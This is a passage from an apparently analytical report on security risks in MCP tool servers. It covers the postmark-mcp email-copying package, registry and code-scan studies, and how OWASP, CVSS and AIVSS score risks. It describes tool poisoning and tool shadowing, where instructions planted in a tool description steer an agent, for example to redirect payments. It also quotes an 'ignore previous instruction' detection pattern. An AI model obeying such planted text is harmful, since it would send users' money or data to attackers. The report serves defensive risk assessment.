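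Typosquatting traditionally relies on misspellings, but tool servers are an easier target because their names follow no fixed pattern. The server for a product called "package" might be `package-mcp`, `mcp-package` or `package-mcp-server`. Li and Gao call abusing such variants affix-squatting. On npm they found 408 groups of servers whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers. That figure measures the opportunity for confusion, since two honest developers can easily give servers for the same product slightly different names.

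Tools can also collide inside a host. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`, and the following happened:

1. Cursor added each server's name to its tool's name, so that the model could tell the two apart.
2. The model chose the tool from the second server on the list.
3. Cursor ignored the added server name when it made the call, and ran the first `send_email` tool it came to.

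The model had chosen correctly, but the email still went to the wrong server. An attacker whose server was listed earlier in the settings file could have collected messages meant for another server without writing a misleading description. Li and Gao reported the behaviour to Cursor, which classed it as a functional issue. The NSA describes a related problem in which software looks up a tool's name in public registries as well as on the local machine, and may load an attacker's code because the name matches.

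### The postmark-mcp incident

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` had been secretly copying its users' emails to its developer. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

According to Koi, the developer took the code of Postmark's own server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident, so users who searched for it there found only the impostor's version.

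The attack worked without deceiving the model. The agent called a tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the agent received a truthful report of success. A confirmation box would have shown only the recipient the model chose, because the server added the extra one afterwards. Limiting the server's network access to Postmark would probably not have helped either, since Postmark itself would have delivered the blind copy. The copies left traces in the email logs, where Koi advised users to look.

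Koi contacted the developer and got no reply, but the package disappeared from npm. This stopped new installations and left existing ones running. Users had to remove the server themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The number of people the attack affected is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and assumed that each of those was an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which Koi presents as a guess. The Hacker News (2025) put the package's total downloads at 1,643.

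The dates also weaken part of Koi's account, in which developers came to rely on the server and recommended it to colleagues before the malicious version was released. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If that is right, users had about two days to come to trust the clean versions. The short interval would also explain why the weekly and total download figures are so close.

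Some later reports overstated what the attack could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* says the added line allowed the server to reset passwords. Koi said only that the copied emails would include password resets. This is still serious, because an attacker may be able to use the link in such an email.

In OWASP's beta, the incident belongs under MCP04 because it closely matches that entry's scenario of a connector with a malicious update. It fits the entry's short definition less well, because the attacker was the package's own publisher rather than someone who had compromised it. MCP09 also applies where an employee installed the server without approval. In the coalition's list, the incident is both a look-alike (threat 5) and an update attack (threat 32).

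### Li and Gao's survey of six registries

Li and Gao also studied how a harmful server could reach users through public registries. In late June and early July 2025, they collected 67,057 server entries from six registries. Smithery and npm store the servers' files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Some entries link to the same code, so there are fewer than 67,057 distinct servers.

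The indexes did not keep checking who owned the code behind their links. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available to others after 90 days. An attacker can then register the name and create a server at the old address, and the index's link will lead users to it. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, of which 212 pointed to account names that anyone could claim. Another 304 links pointed to the former names of accounts that had since been renamed. GitHub redirects an old name to the new one only until somebody registers the old name.

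These 516 entries make up about 1% of the four indexes. Li and Gao did not take over any of the accounts and do not report that anyone else had. They also searched 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so and found nine GitHub tokens that developers had pasted in by mistake, five of them still valid. Someone who copied a valid token could have altered its owner's servers. Li and Gao reported the tokens to mcp.so and received no reply, but when they repeated the search they found only one token, which had expired.

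To check the code itself, the researchers wrote a program called MCPInspect. It uses Semgrep to search source code for patterns typical of security flaws, and it checks whether a flaw lies in code that an agent can call. It flagged 833 servers in the four indexes: 377 from mcp.so, 157 from Pulse MCP, 151 from MCP Store and 148 from MCP Market.

MCPInspect extracted tools from only about 31,000 of the 67,057 servers, so the 833 it flagged were about 2.7% of those it could check. That share is approximate, because a server listed in several indexes may be counted more than once and some of the alarms were false. The researchers checked 41 of the flagged mcp.so servers by hand and confirmed 37. They did not measure how many flaws the program missed, and it could read only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A confirmed flaw meant that input reached a dangerous function without any check, which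 is a good reason to fix the server but not evidence of an attack.

Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store vets its servers better than the other catalogues do, because MCPInspect flagged 1.2% of its servers, compared with 4.44% for mcp.so. Their other results give little support to this, since MCP Store had the highest share of entries with no content (4.25%) and 155 of the 304 entries with reclaimable former names.

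MCPInspect also flagged 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions. It searched for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for tags that mark a passage as important. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including one that its author made vulnerable on purpose for teaching. Five had descriptions with instructions to call another tool by name, which is harmless unless two tools share that name.

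The study therefore found many carelessly written servers and hardly any sign of malicious ones, but its methods were not designed to detect most malicious servers. The word search would have missed an attacker's instruction that was phrased politely. A server that had not yet turned harmful would have looked clean. Even `postmark-mcp` version 1.0.16 would probably have passed, since a line that adds a recipient to an email is neither a typical coding flaw nor a suspicious description.

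### What the official MCP Registry checks

The MCP project launched its own registry as a preview in September 2025, and the legal-AI company Vaquill found that it was still labelled a preview in the documentation on 12 October 2026. The registry stores descriptions of servers and links to them, but no code. Its main check is on the publisher's identity. A server's name begins with a namespace, which is either a GitHub account or a web domain written backwards. According to the project's README on pkg.go.dev, only someone logged in to GitHub as "domdomegg", or working from that account's repositories, can publish under `io.github.domdomegg`. To use `me.adamjones`, a publisher must prove control of the domain adamjones.me.

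The registry also checks that publishers control the packages they list, which prevents people from listing someone else's package as their own. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires an npm package to contain the server's registry name. A copy of the official requirements at Glama (2026) adds that packages must come from trusted public registries.

None of these checks examines what the code does. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to marketplaces that reuse the official registry's data. It tells makers of host applications to get their server lists from those marketplaces instead of directly from the official registry. During the registry's development, one of its maintainers told Socket, a software security company, that the team was postponing code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning until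 after the first version.

Maintainers moderate servers mostly after listing them. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project invited users to report servers that contain malicious code or impersonate a legitimate service, so that maintainers could remove them from public view. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

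If the developer of `postmark-mcp` had used the official registry, the identity check would have stopped them from publishing under Postmark's domain. They could still have published a server called `postmark-mcp` under their own GitHub name, with a link to their own package, and passed every check because they owned both. A careful user could have noticed that the namespace was not Postmark's if the host or marketplace displayed the full name.

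The identity checks have also had flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* includes a 2026 advisory about container images, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. To confirm who owned an image, the MCP Registry fetched information from the service that stored it. If that service rejected the request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing. For every other type of package, a failed request stopped publication.

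## How are the risks ranked, and what does the order mean?

The main catalogues give no reason to read their numbering as a ranking by severity or frequency. A security team with ten categories of risk and money for three controls therefore has no reason, on the numbering alone, to start at MCP01 and work down.

| List | Order or level | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP MCP Top 10 (beta) | MCP01 to MCP10 | No stated basis |
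| Coalition for Secure AI, categories | MCP-T1 to MCP-T12 | Layers of the system |
| Coalition for Secure AI, threats | Tiers 1 to 3 | Novelty |
| NSA | Headings without numbers | No ranking |
| Cisco | A severity level for each MCP threat type | Cisco's judgement of severity |

### The ten numbers in OWASP's beta

OWASP describes the ten entries as "the most critical security concerns" for systems that use MCP. This is a claim about which risks belong on the list, and the project page gives no count, score or vote for ranking them. The pilot phase may not settle the ranking either, since OWASP asks in the road map for feedback on usability and coverage but does not mention the order.

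Until OWASP explains the order, the numbers are best treated as labels. A vendor that advertises protection against "the top three MCP risks" claims to address leaked secrets, growing permissions and tool poisoning. The project page doesn't show that these three are worse than command injection (MCP05), which can give an attacker control of a machine.

### How OWASP ranks web risks

OWASP's list for web applications has a stated basis. OWASP (2025) compiled the current edition, the eighth, in roughly these steps:

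1. Security companies and other donors contributed test results for more than 2.8 million applications.
2. For each type of weakness in the CWE list, OWASP worked out the share of applications with at least one instance. An application with 4,000 instances counted the same as one with four, because automated tools report every repetition and human testers tend to report a weakness once.
3. OWASP estimated how easy each weakness is to exploit and how much technical harm it does. It used the average CVSS scores of known vulnerabilities of that type, drawing on about 175,000 records.
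4. It grouped the weaknesses into categories, by cause instead of symptom where possible, and ranked 12 categories on the data.
5. Practitioners voted in a survey on risks that the data might miss. Eight of the final ten categories came from the data and two from the survey.

The ranking reflects more than frequency. Cryptographic failures appeared in 3.80% of applications on average and broken access control in 3.73%, yet broken access control is first and cryptographic failures are fourth. Software supply chain failures are third, although they had the fewest occurrences in the data. Known vulnerabilities in that category had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact, and the survey's respondents voted for it overwhelmingly. Outsiders can see what went into the order and object to it, but they can't recompute it because OWASP's introduction to the list doesn't give a formula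 for combining these factors.

OWASP includes the survey because test data describe the past. Researchers need time to find a new kind of weakness, and testers need more time to automate a check and run it on thousands of applications. This delay is a bigger problem for tool servers, whose protocol is only two years old.

A purely statistical ranking of MCP risks might also rest on very few records. MITRE, the organisation behind CWE, had this problem when it ranked the weaknesses behind vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited. Below tenth place in its 2025 data, a single extra record could change a weakness's rank, and the weakness in eleventh place had only four records. For the MCP list, OWASP could start by surveying practitioners, since a survey needs no test data. Readers would then know that the order reflected practitioners' opinions.

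Positions also move between editions. Security misconfiguration rose from fifth to second on the web list, which OWASP attributes to its being more common in the new data. Excessive agency, or giving a model more freedom to act than it should have, rose from sixth to third on the 2026 list for LLM applications (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*). A rise like this is a strong reason for a company to change its plans only if the risk itself has grown, but it could also mean that testers have become better at finding the risk or that voters have been reading about it.

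### Novelty in the coalition's tiers

"Tier 1" sounds like the most serious tier, but the Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats by how much they owe to MCP:

- Tier 1 (seven threats specific to MCP): identity spoofing, tool poisoning, full schema poisoning, resource content poisoning, look-alike names, shadow servers and overreliance on the model.
- Tier 2 (eight known threats that MCP changes or makes worse): examples are prompt injection, confused deputies, poor separation between customers, and approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests for permission that they stop reading them.
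- Tier 3 (19 conventional threats): examples are stolen credentials, excessive permissions, command injection and compromised suppliers.

A tier 3 threat can easily be the most dangerous one in a particular system. Command injection is in tier 3, yet a command injection flaw in mcp-remote let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The coalition's examples of significant incidents also include a case of privilege escalation, which its table lists as a conventional threat. A flaw in the WordPress plugin AI Engine let attackers gain extra privileges through MCP and affected more than 100,000 sites before a patch in June 2025. A tier 1 threat, on the other hand, can pose little danger, since a shadow server might be a colleague's script that converts units.

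The tiers are more useful for deciding what a team needs to learn. An experienced web-security team probably has scanners and procedures for much of tier 3 but may never have seen a poisoned tool description. The sorting is rough even for this purpose, because identity spoofing is in tier 1 although attackers were impersonating legitimate users long before MCP.

### One severity level for every server

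Cisco's severity levels come closer to ranking threats by danger. But Cisco gives each threat type one level, so a threat is rated the same on a server that reads the weather as on one that moves money.

Chang and colleagues allow for such differences elsewhere in their framework by advising organisations to consider which operations and data matter most to them, how much risk they accept, which threats are common in their industry, what the law requires and how their systems fit together. A bank and a games studio could therefore use the same framework but test for different attacks first. Cisco doesn't rank the risks for them, so each would need a way to score its own.

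### What CVSS leaves out

A CVSS 4.0 base score depends on whether the attack works over the internet, how complicated it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. It also depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any systems beyond it. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

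This works well for the mcp-remote flaw, which was a programming mistake in certain versions of one program. Tool poisoning is harder to score. A weather server with a doctored description may contain no programming mistake, because it sends the text its author intended. The harm depends on whether the model follows the instruction in that description, what other tools the agent has, and whether a person checks the action first.

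The security vendor Spektion argues that CVSS 4.0 does not account for the dynamic nature of agents. OWASP's document on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) gives the example of a SQL injection flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The likely harm is much greater if the same flaw is in an agent that reads the database, interprets the results and emails the data to a competitor without asking anyone.

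CVSS can capture some of this difference. An assessor who knows everything the agent can reach can give higher scores for harm to other systems, and CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting a score to a particular organisation. But it has no metric for how readily a model follows planted instructions, or for how many steps an agent may take before a person sees what it is doing.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

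OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology was written for ordinary applications, but it rates the risk to a particular business, so an assessor can use it to distinguish between two servers. The assessor answers eight questions about likelihood (four about the attackers and four about the vulnerability) and eight about impact (four technical and four business). Each possible answer has a score from 0 to 9.

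The assessor averages the scores for likelihood and, separately, those for impact. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A grid then gives the severity:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP prefers business impact to technical impact if the assessor has good information about the business. This choice can change the severity rating. In OWASP's example, the likelihood is medium (4.375), the technical impact is high (7.25) and the business impact is low (2.25). The severity would be High based on technical impact, but OWASP rates it Low based on business impact.

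### Tool poisoning on two servers

Suppose a company uses the methodology to assess tool poisoning (MCP03) for two third-party servers. The first is a read-only weather server, connected to an agent that has no other tools. A poisoned tool description on this server could cause the model to give a false forecast or send the server's operator a few details about the user.

The second server lets an agent pay invoices without a person approving each payment. The agent can also read the payment records of thousands of people. A poisoned tool description could make the model pay the attacker and copy those records into the payment references. In both cases, the attacker is an outside developer who can change the tool's description.

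The options and their scores in this table are OWASP's, while the choice between them is a judgement about two imaginary servers.

| Factor | Weather server | Payments server |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 6 (network and programming skills) | 6 |
| Motive | 1 (low or no reward) | 9 (high reward) |
| Opportunity | 4 (special access required) | 4 |
| Size of the group | 5 (partners) | 5 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 (easy) | 7 |
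| Ease of exploit | 5 (easy) | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 (public knowledge) | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | 8 (logged without review) | 8 |
| Likelihood | 45 ÷ 8 = 5.625, medium | 53 ÷ 8 = 6.625, high |
| Financial damage | 1 (less than the cost of a fix) | 7 (significant effect on annual profit) |
| Damage to reputation | 1 (minimal) | 5 (loss of goodwill) |
| Non-compliance | 2 (minor violation) | 5 (clear violation) |
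| Privacy violation | 3 (one individual) | 7 (thousands of people) |
| Business impact | 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75, low | 24 ÷ 4 = 6.0, high |
| Severity | Low | Critical |

Seven of the eight likelihood scores are the same because the attack is the same. But the attacker has more to gain from the payments server and the company has far more to lose, so MCP03 gets two ratings that are three bands apart. No fixed position for it in a general list could be right for both servers.

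### Changing one answer

Some of these scores are little better than guesses, so it is worth checking how much depends on each one.

| Change to one answer | New average | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weather server: "possible reward" for the attacker (motive 1 → 4) | Likelihood 6.0 | Low → Medium |
| Payments server: hundreds of people affected instead of thousands (7 → 5) | Impact 5.5 | Critical → High |
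| Payments server: someone reviews the logs (8 → 3) | Likelihood 6.0 | Still Critical |
| Payments server: active detection of attacks (8 → 1) | Likelihood 5.75 | Critical → High |

The first two changes are small, and sensible assessors could easily disagree about them, but each moves the severity by a whole band. The third, reviewing the logs, improves security but leaves the rating unchanged, so a manager who looked only at the bands might conclude that it was a waste of money.

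The order of the two servers is much less likely to change than either rating. No change to a single answer can raise the weather server above Medium or bring the payments server below High. If the company only wants to know which server to deal with first, it doesn't need to settle the argument about hundreds or thousands of people.

A change to the agent can have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose someone connects the weather server to the agent that pays invoices. An attacker could now use tool shadowing, putting a false rule about where to send payments in the weather tool's description for the model to read. The attacker could then gain as much, and the company could lose as much, as in an attack through the payments server, so the weather server's rating rises from Low to Critical without any change to its code. The company therefore has to score each server together with everything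 else the agent can reach, and score it again when it adds a tool.

The skill factor is a weak point of the methodology. It scores more skilled attackers higher, so an attack by people with no technical skills appears less likely. But a poisoned description can be a few sentences of plain English, and the attack should be more worrying because almost anyone could write one. If the assessor assumed expert attackers (a skill score of 9 instead of 6), the weather server's likelihood would rise to 6.0 and its severity from Low to Medium, even though the attack doesn't need that expertise. OWASP acknowledges that people have long argued about how to weight skill and refers readers to more mature methods, including NIST's guide to risk assessments.

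Organisations may also change the factors, scores and weights. For agents, it would be useful to add a likelihood factor for whether a person has to approve each action. OWASP suggests checking any changes against ratings from a group of experts.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and increases it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026 and called the system early-stage. The calculation has four steps:

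1. The assessor scores the vulnerability with CVSS version 4.0. Scores from version 3.1 are not suitable, because the metrics differ.
2. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics: autonomy, power of its tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and ability to modify itself. The total is F.
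3. The assessor chooses a threat multiplier, T. It is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97.
4. The assessor chooses a mitigation factor, M. It is 1.00 for weak or absent countermeasures, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The final score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

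The middle part, the uplift, adds a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. This share grows with the agent's capabilities.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1, which is low severity. The assistant scores 6.5 for its characteristics, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score is 7.1, which is high severity.

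Because most of the score comes from the agent, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before putting much effort into fixing the flaw itself. For example, if the assistant's memory lasted only one session, the memory factor would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the final score to 6.7, which is medium.

The choice of multiplier can have a larger effect. If no exploit were known, the assistant's original score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7. OWASP justifies its high default by pointing out that many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, so an attacker can use a published example almost immediately. This argument is reasonable in the case of tool poisoning, because the published examples are sentences that anyone could copy.

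### Problems with AIVSS scores

AIVSS separates risks less clearly than CVSS does. OWASP scored ten scenarios, one for each risk on its AIVSS list. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. Under AIVSS, which raises the CVSS scores, seven are critical and three high. This is partly because all the examples assume weak or absent countermeasures, but a team deciding which of the ten risks to address first will get little help from a method that rates seven of them critical.

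The mitigation factor can then lower the score substantially. Partial countermeasures limit the final score to 8.3, so no risk can be rated critical, and strong ones limit it to 6.7, so none can be rated even high. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the ten characteristics raise the score from 9.4 to 9.9, but a claim of strong countermeasures would reduce it to 6.6, well below the CVSS score that OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong countermeasures as provisional and says it came from a consensus among the designers. A supplier that reports a medium AIVSS score should therefore show how it tested its countermeasures.

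AIVSS can also count the same fact twice. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score for harm to other systems and also gives the agent the maximum score for interacting with other agents. The effect is small here because the CVSS score was already close to 10, but it could be larger for a flaw with a lower CVSS score.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or to rank findings by decimal points within a band. The scores put risks in order but do not measure the distance between them, so a finding at 9.7 is not meaningfully worse than one at 9.4. The same caution applies to the Risk Rating Methodology, which averages scores that OWASP chose rather than measured on a common scale, such as 9 for "high reward" and 4 for "possible reward".

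A team that uses the MCP Top 10 also has to match its categories to the ten AIVSS risks, because OWASP's format for AIVSS reports accepts no others. Tool poisoning, for example, would normally go under "Agentic AI Tool Misuse", which includes malicious changes to tool specifications.

The AIVSS document describes its list as being in "descending order of expert-assessed severity", but it also includes a December 2025 survey in which the project's contributors ranked the risks differently. Tool misuse is first on the list and access control violations are second. In the survey, access control violations came first, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals, which are seventh and tenth on the list. Tool misuse was in the survey's second group. The differences between the average ratings were fairly small, with the largest covering 31% of the available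 range. A team that started with the first risk on the list would be relying on an order that the contributors did not reproduce.

The project is also working on a decision-tree method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. OWASP intends it to be used alongside AIVSS to decide what a particular organisation should do in response to a given severity band.

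## Do the rankings agree with measured weaknesses and attacks?

The numbered order of OWASP's ten categories does not match the measurements published so far. Analyses of server code find missing access checks (MCP07) most often, while command injection (MCP05) dominates published vulnerability records. Tests on models show that tool poisoning (MCP03) and prompt injection (MCP06) can work, but do not measure how often attackers try them. OWASP never said its numbers were a ranking, so the mismatch is not a mistake in the list.

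### A code analysis of 222 servers

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, examined 222 open-source servers written in Python. They searched GitHub for projects with more than 100 stars, which are a rough sign of popularity, and excluded client programs, test suites and servers that someone had made vulnerable on purpose. The analysis had four steps:

1. Three programs searched the code for weaknesses. CodeQL and Joern trace how data moves through a program, and Cisco's MCP Scanner looks for risky or malicious tools. The Cisco scanner ran on only some of the projects and read at most five files in each.
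2. The researchers matched the findings to types of weakness in CWE.
3. They linked each type of weakness to the attack methods in CAPEC that exploit it.
4. They used ratings from both databases to score each type of weakness, and then each server.

Of the 222 servers, 191 (86.0%) had at least one weakness that the researchers could match to CWE. The 15,962 findings covered 51 types, five of which made up about three-quarters of the total: missing authorisation (30.4%), exposure of sensitive information (15.9%), missing authentication (15.3%), improper authentication (7.4%) and SQL injection (6.7%). The three authentication and authorisation types made up 53% of all findings and fit OWASP's MCP07.

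### How the risk index works

The risk index multiplies likelihood by impact. For one type of weakness, the formula is:

Risk = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)

LA is CAPEC's rating for the likelihood of an attack, and LE is CWE's rating for the likelihood that an attacker can exploit the weakness. MI is the number of development stages at which the weakness can enter the software. TS is CAPEC's rating for the typical severity of an attack, and CC is the number of different consequences CWE lists.

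Path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to escape a permitted folder, has a likelihood of 9 (LA 3 × LE 3 × MI 1) and an impact of 15 (TS 5 × CC 3), so its risk is 135. On the paper's published scale, where the highest-scoring weakness has 100, path traversal has 33.3 and SQL injection has 83.3.

Parts of this formula are hard to justify. A mistake that can enter at two stages of development isn't twice as likely to attract an attack, and two minor consequences can be less serious than a single disastrous one. CWE also has no likelihood rating for 76.4% of its weaknesses. When either CWE or CAPEC lacked a rating, the researchers used the other's, so for some weaknesses the formula multiplies a single estimate by itself.

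A server's score combines the risk of its weaknesses with the number of findings:

Server score = √(Σ(f × w²) ÷ N) × log₁₀(N + 1)

Here f is the number of findings of one type, w is the risk index of that type, and N is the total number of findings. The square root gives a kind of average that favours high-risk weaknesses, and the logarithm stops large numbers of findings from dominating the score. For example, a server with 99 findings of missing authorisation (index 33.3) would score 33.3 × 2 = 66.6, while a server with nine findings of SQL injection (index 83.3) would score 83.3 × 1 = 83.3 and rank higher.

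Finally, the researchers took the logarithm of each score and rescaled the results so that the lowest server got 0 and the highest 100. They divided this range into five equal bands. Of the 191 servers with a score, 47.6% were in the High band and 18.3% in Very High. Together, these two bands contain about 57% of all 222 servers.

The bands compare the servers only with one another. If every server's score fell by half, each would stay in the same band, because the researchers would rescale the new scores in the same way. "Very High" therefore means that a server scored badly relative to the rest of this sample, and it can't be compared with a Critical rating from OWASP's methodology.

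The researchers did not study how prompt injection affects a model. Their "Prompt" group has 3.9% of the findings, but these are coding weaknesses such as poor input checks, so the figure does not measure how common prompt injection is. The weakness in their data closest to prompt injection is the confused deputy, which has an index of only 5.0. They warn that its real risk depends on what the server can reach and may be higher.

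They also report that weaknesses combine into "exploit chains". For example, 87% of servers with weaknesses in their tools also had weaknesses in the group that covers access control. But at least 154 of all 191 servers (81%) had a weakness in that group, so the overlap is only slightly larger than chance would produce. The overlap also doesn't show that an attacker could use one weakness to reach the other.

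### How many findings can an attacker use?

A static analyser reads code without running it, so its findings are unconfirmed. For example, if it reports missing authentication in a local server that uses only the standard streams, there may be nothing to fix, because no other machine can connect. Kumar and colleagues sent demonstrations of attacks to the maintainers of affected projects, but their paper doesn't give the share of the 15,962 findings they confirmed.

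That share can be very small. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories for vulnerabilities. Only 4.1% of those it identified were exploitable. Li and Gao, by contrast, confirmed most of the flagged servers they checked by hand, but they didn't require proof that an attack would work. Neither result can be applied to the 222 Python servers.

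Intent is even harder to judge from code. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that a preliminary AI audit flagged nearly 8% of servers as possibly malicious. The post also notes that well-meaning developers publish code with critical vulnerabilities too, so the 8% isn't a count of malicious servers.

### How many servers let anyone in?

Published shares of servers without authentication range from under a quarter to all of them, partly because researchers measured different things.

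In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

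*Exposed by Design* gives a much higher figure, 91.8%, for servers without OAuth, but some of those require a token or key instead. In a July 2026 scan from the study, 106 of 464 servers offered tools to callers with no credentials.

Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers on the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all of them showed their list of tools to anyone who asked. That doesn't prove the servers would also have run those tools for a stranger, and the researchers didn't check the other 1,743.

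| Source | Servers | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Tools offered with no authentication | 40.55% |
| *Exposed by Design*, one scan | 464 | Tools offered with no credentials | 22.8% |
| *Exposed by Design*, audited servers | 414 | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Goldberg | 119 | Tool list visible without a login | 100% |

The first two rows measure nearly the same thing but differ widely. The researchers searched in different places, and the set of servers changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in the July scan, 193 had disappeared three days later.

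Another common figure, 38%, has no traceable source. *30 CVEs in 60 Days*, by AI Agent Digest, attributes it to a scan of 560 servers but doesn't say who ran it. *MCP Security 2026* (2026), a blog post, gives "38–41%" and credits "Invariant Labs / community scans". Until somebody identifies the scan, the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is a better figure to quote, because they explain how they got it.

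Counts of exposed servers vary even more than the shares. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Much of this increase probably came from finding existing servers, because Censys had started scanning only on 24 April. Saleme's *May 2026* (2026) reports that a Trend Micro update, also on 28 April, put the number of exposed servers at 1,467.

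### How much harm can an open server do?

Some servers have no login because they offer only public information, such as weather forecasts. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

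Censys found about 90 services with tools named `run_command`, `execute_command` or something similar. It didn't try to run the tools, so some services may have rejected the calls. Others may have been honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys suspected this of a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server", which offered what looked like a collection of API keys. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes tools that did return secrets, including a database address with its login details.

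Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of these servers, they found a flaw in how new clients register, the step that the confused-deputy attack exploits. The sample was not random, though. The researchers had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well have been better protected.

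All these scans miss local servers that use the standard streams, so a company whose developers run third-party servers on their laptops can't use the 40.55% to estimate its risk. The scans are more relevant to a company that puts its own server online. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes probes that search websites for MCP servers, so the operator of an open server can't rely on it staying hidden.

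### What kinds of flaws receive CVE numbers?

Two teams searched CVE records for flaws in MCP software until February 2026. Both had to discard many records in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 records and kept 24. Eleven of these flaws were in servers, eight in clients and five in software kits. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 116 records and kept 35, all in open-source servers. It added 18 flaws from GitHub discussions, for a total of 53.

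| Type of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 (29%) | 27 (51%) |
| Path traversal | 5 (21%) | 9 (17%) |
| Code injection or remote code execution | 4 (17%) | 2 (4%) |
| Unauthorised access | 2 (8%) | 6 (11%) |
| DNS rebinding | 2 (8%) | 4 (8%) |
| Other | 4 (17%) | 5 (9%) |
| Total | 24 | 53 |

Both teams found command injection most often. That agreement is better evidence than either team's total, because the totals depend heavily on what each team counted as an MCP flaw. From almost the same number of records, one team kept 11 server flaws and the other kept 35.

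He and colleagues report that 21 of the 24 flaws they studied were critical or high in severity. They suggest that servers' access to files, databases and other services makes ordinary mistakes more harmful, but warn that the sample is small. Researchers may also be less likely to request a CVE number for a trivial flaw. Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git, so a careful review of one popular server can noticeably change the statistics.

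Later disclosures may change the rankings again. Akamai (2026) found flaws in three popular database servers, including SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data. The flaw in the server for Apache Pinot has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

A CVE count also doesn't show how long users remain exposed. In the data from Shi and colleagues, maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, and unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Four of the 41 fixes the team examined left the flaw exploitable.

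### Where "30 CVEs in 60 days" came from

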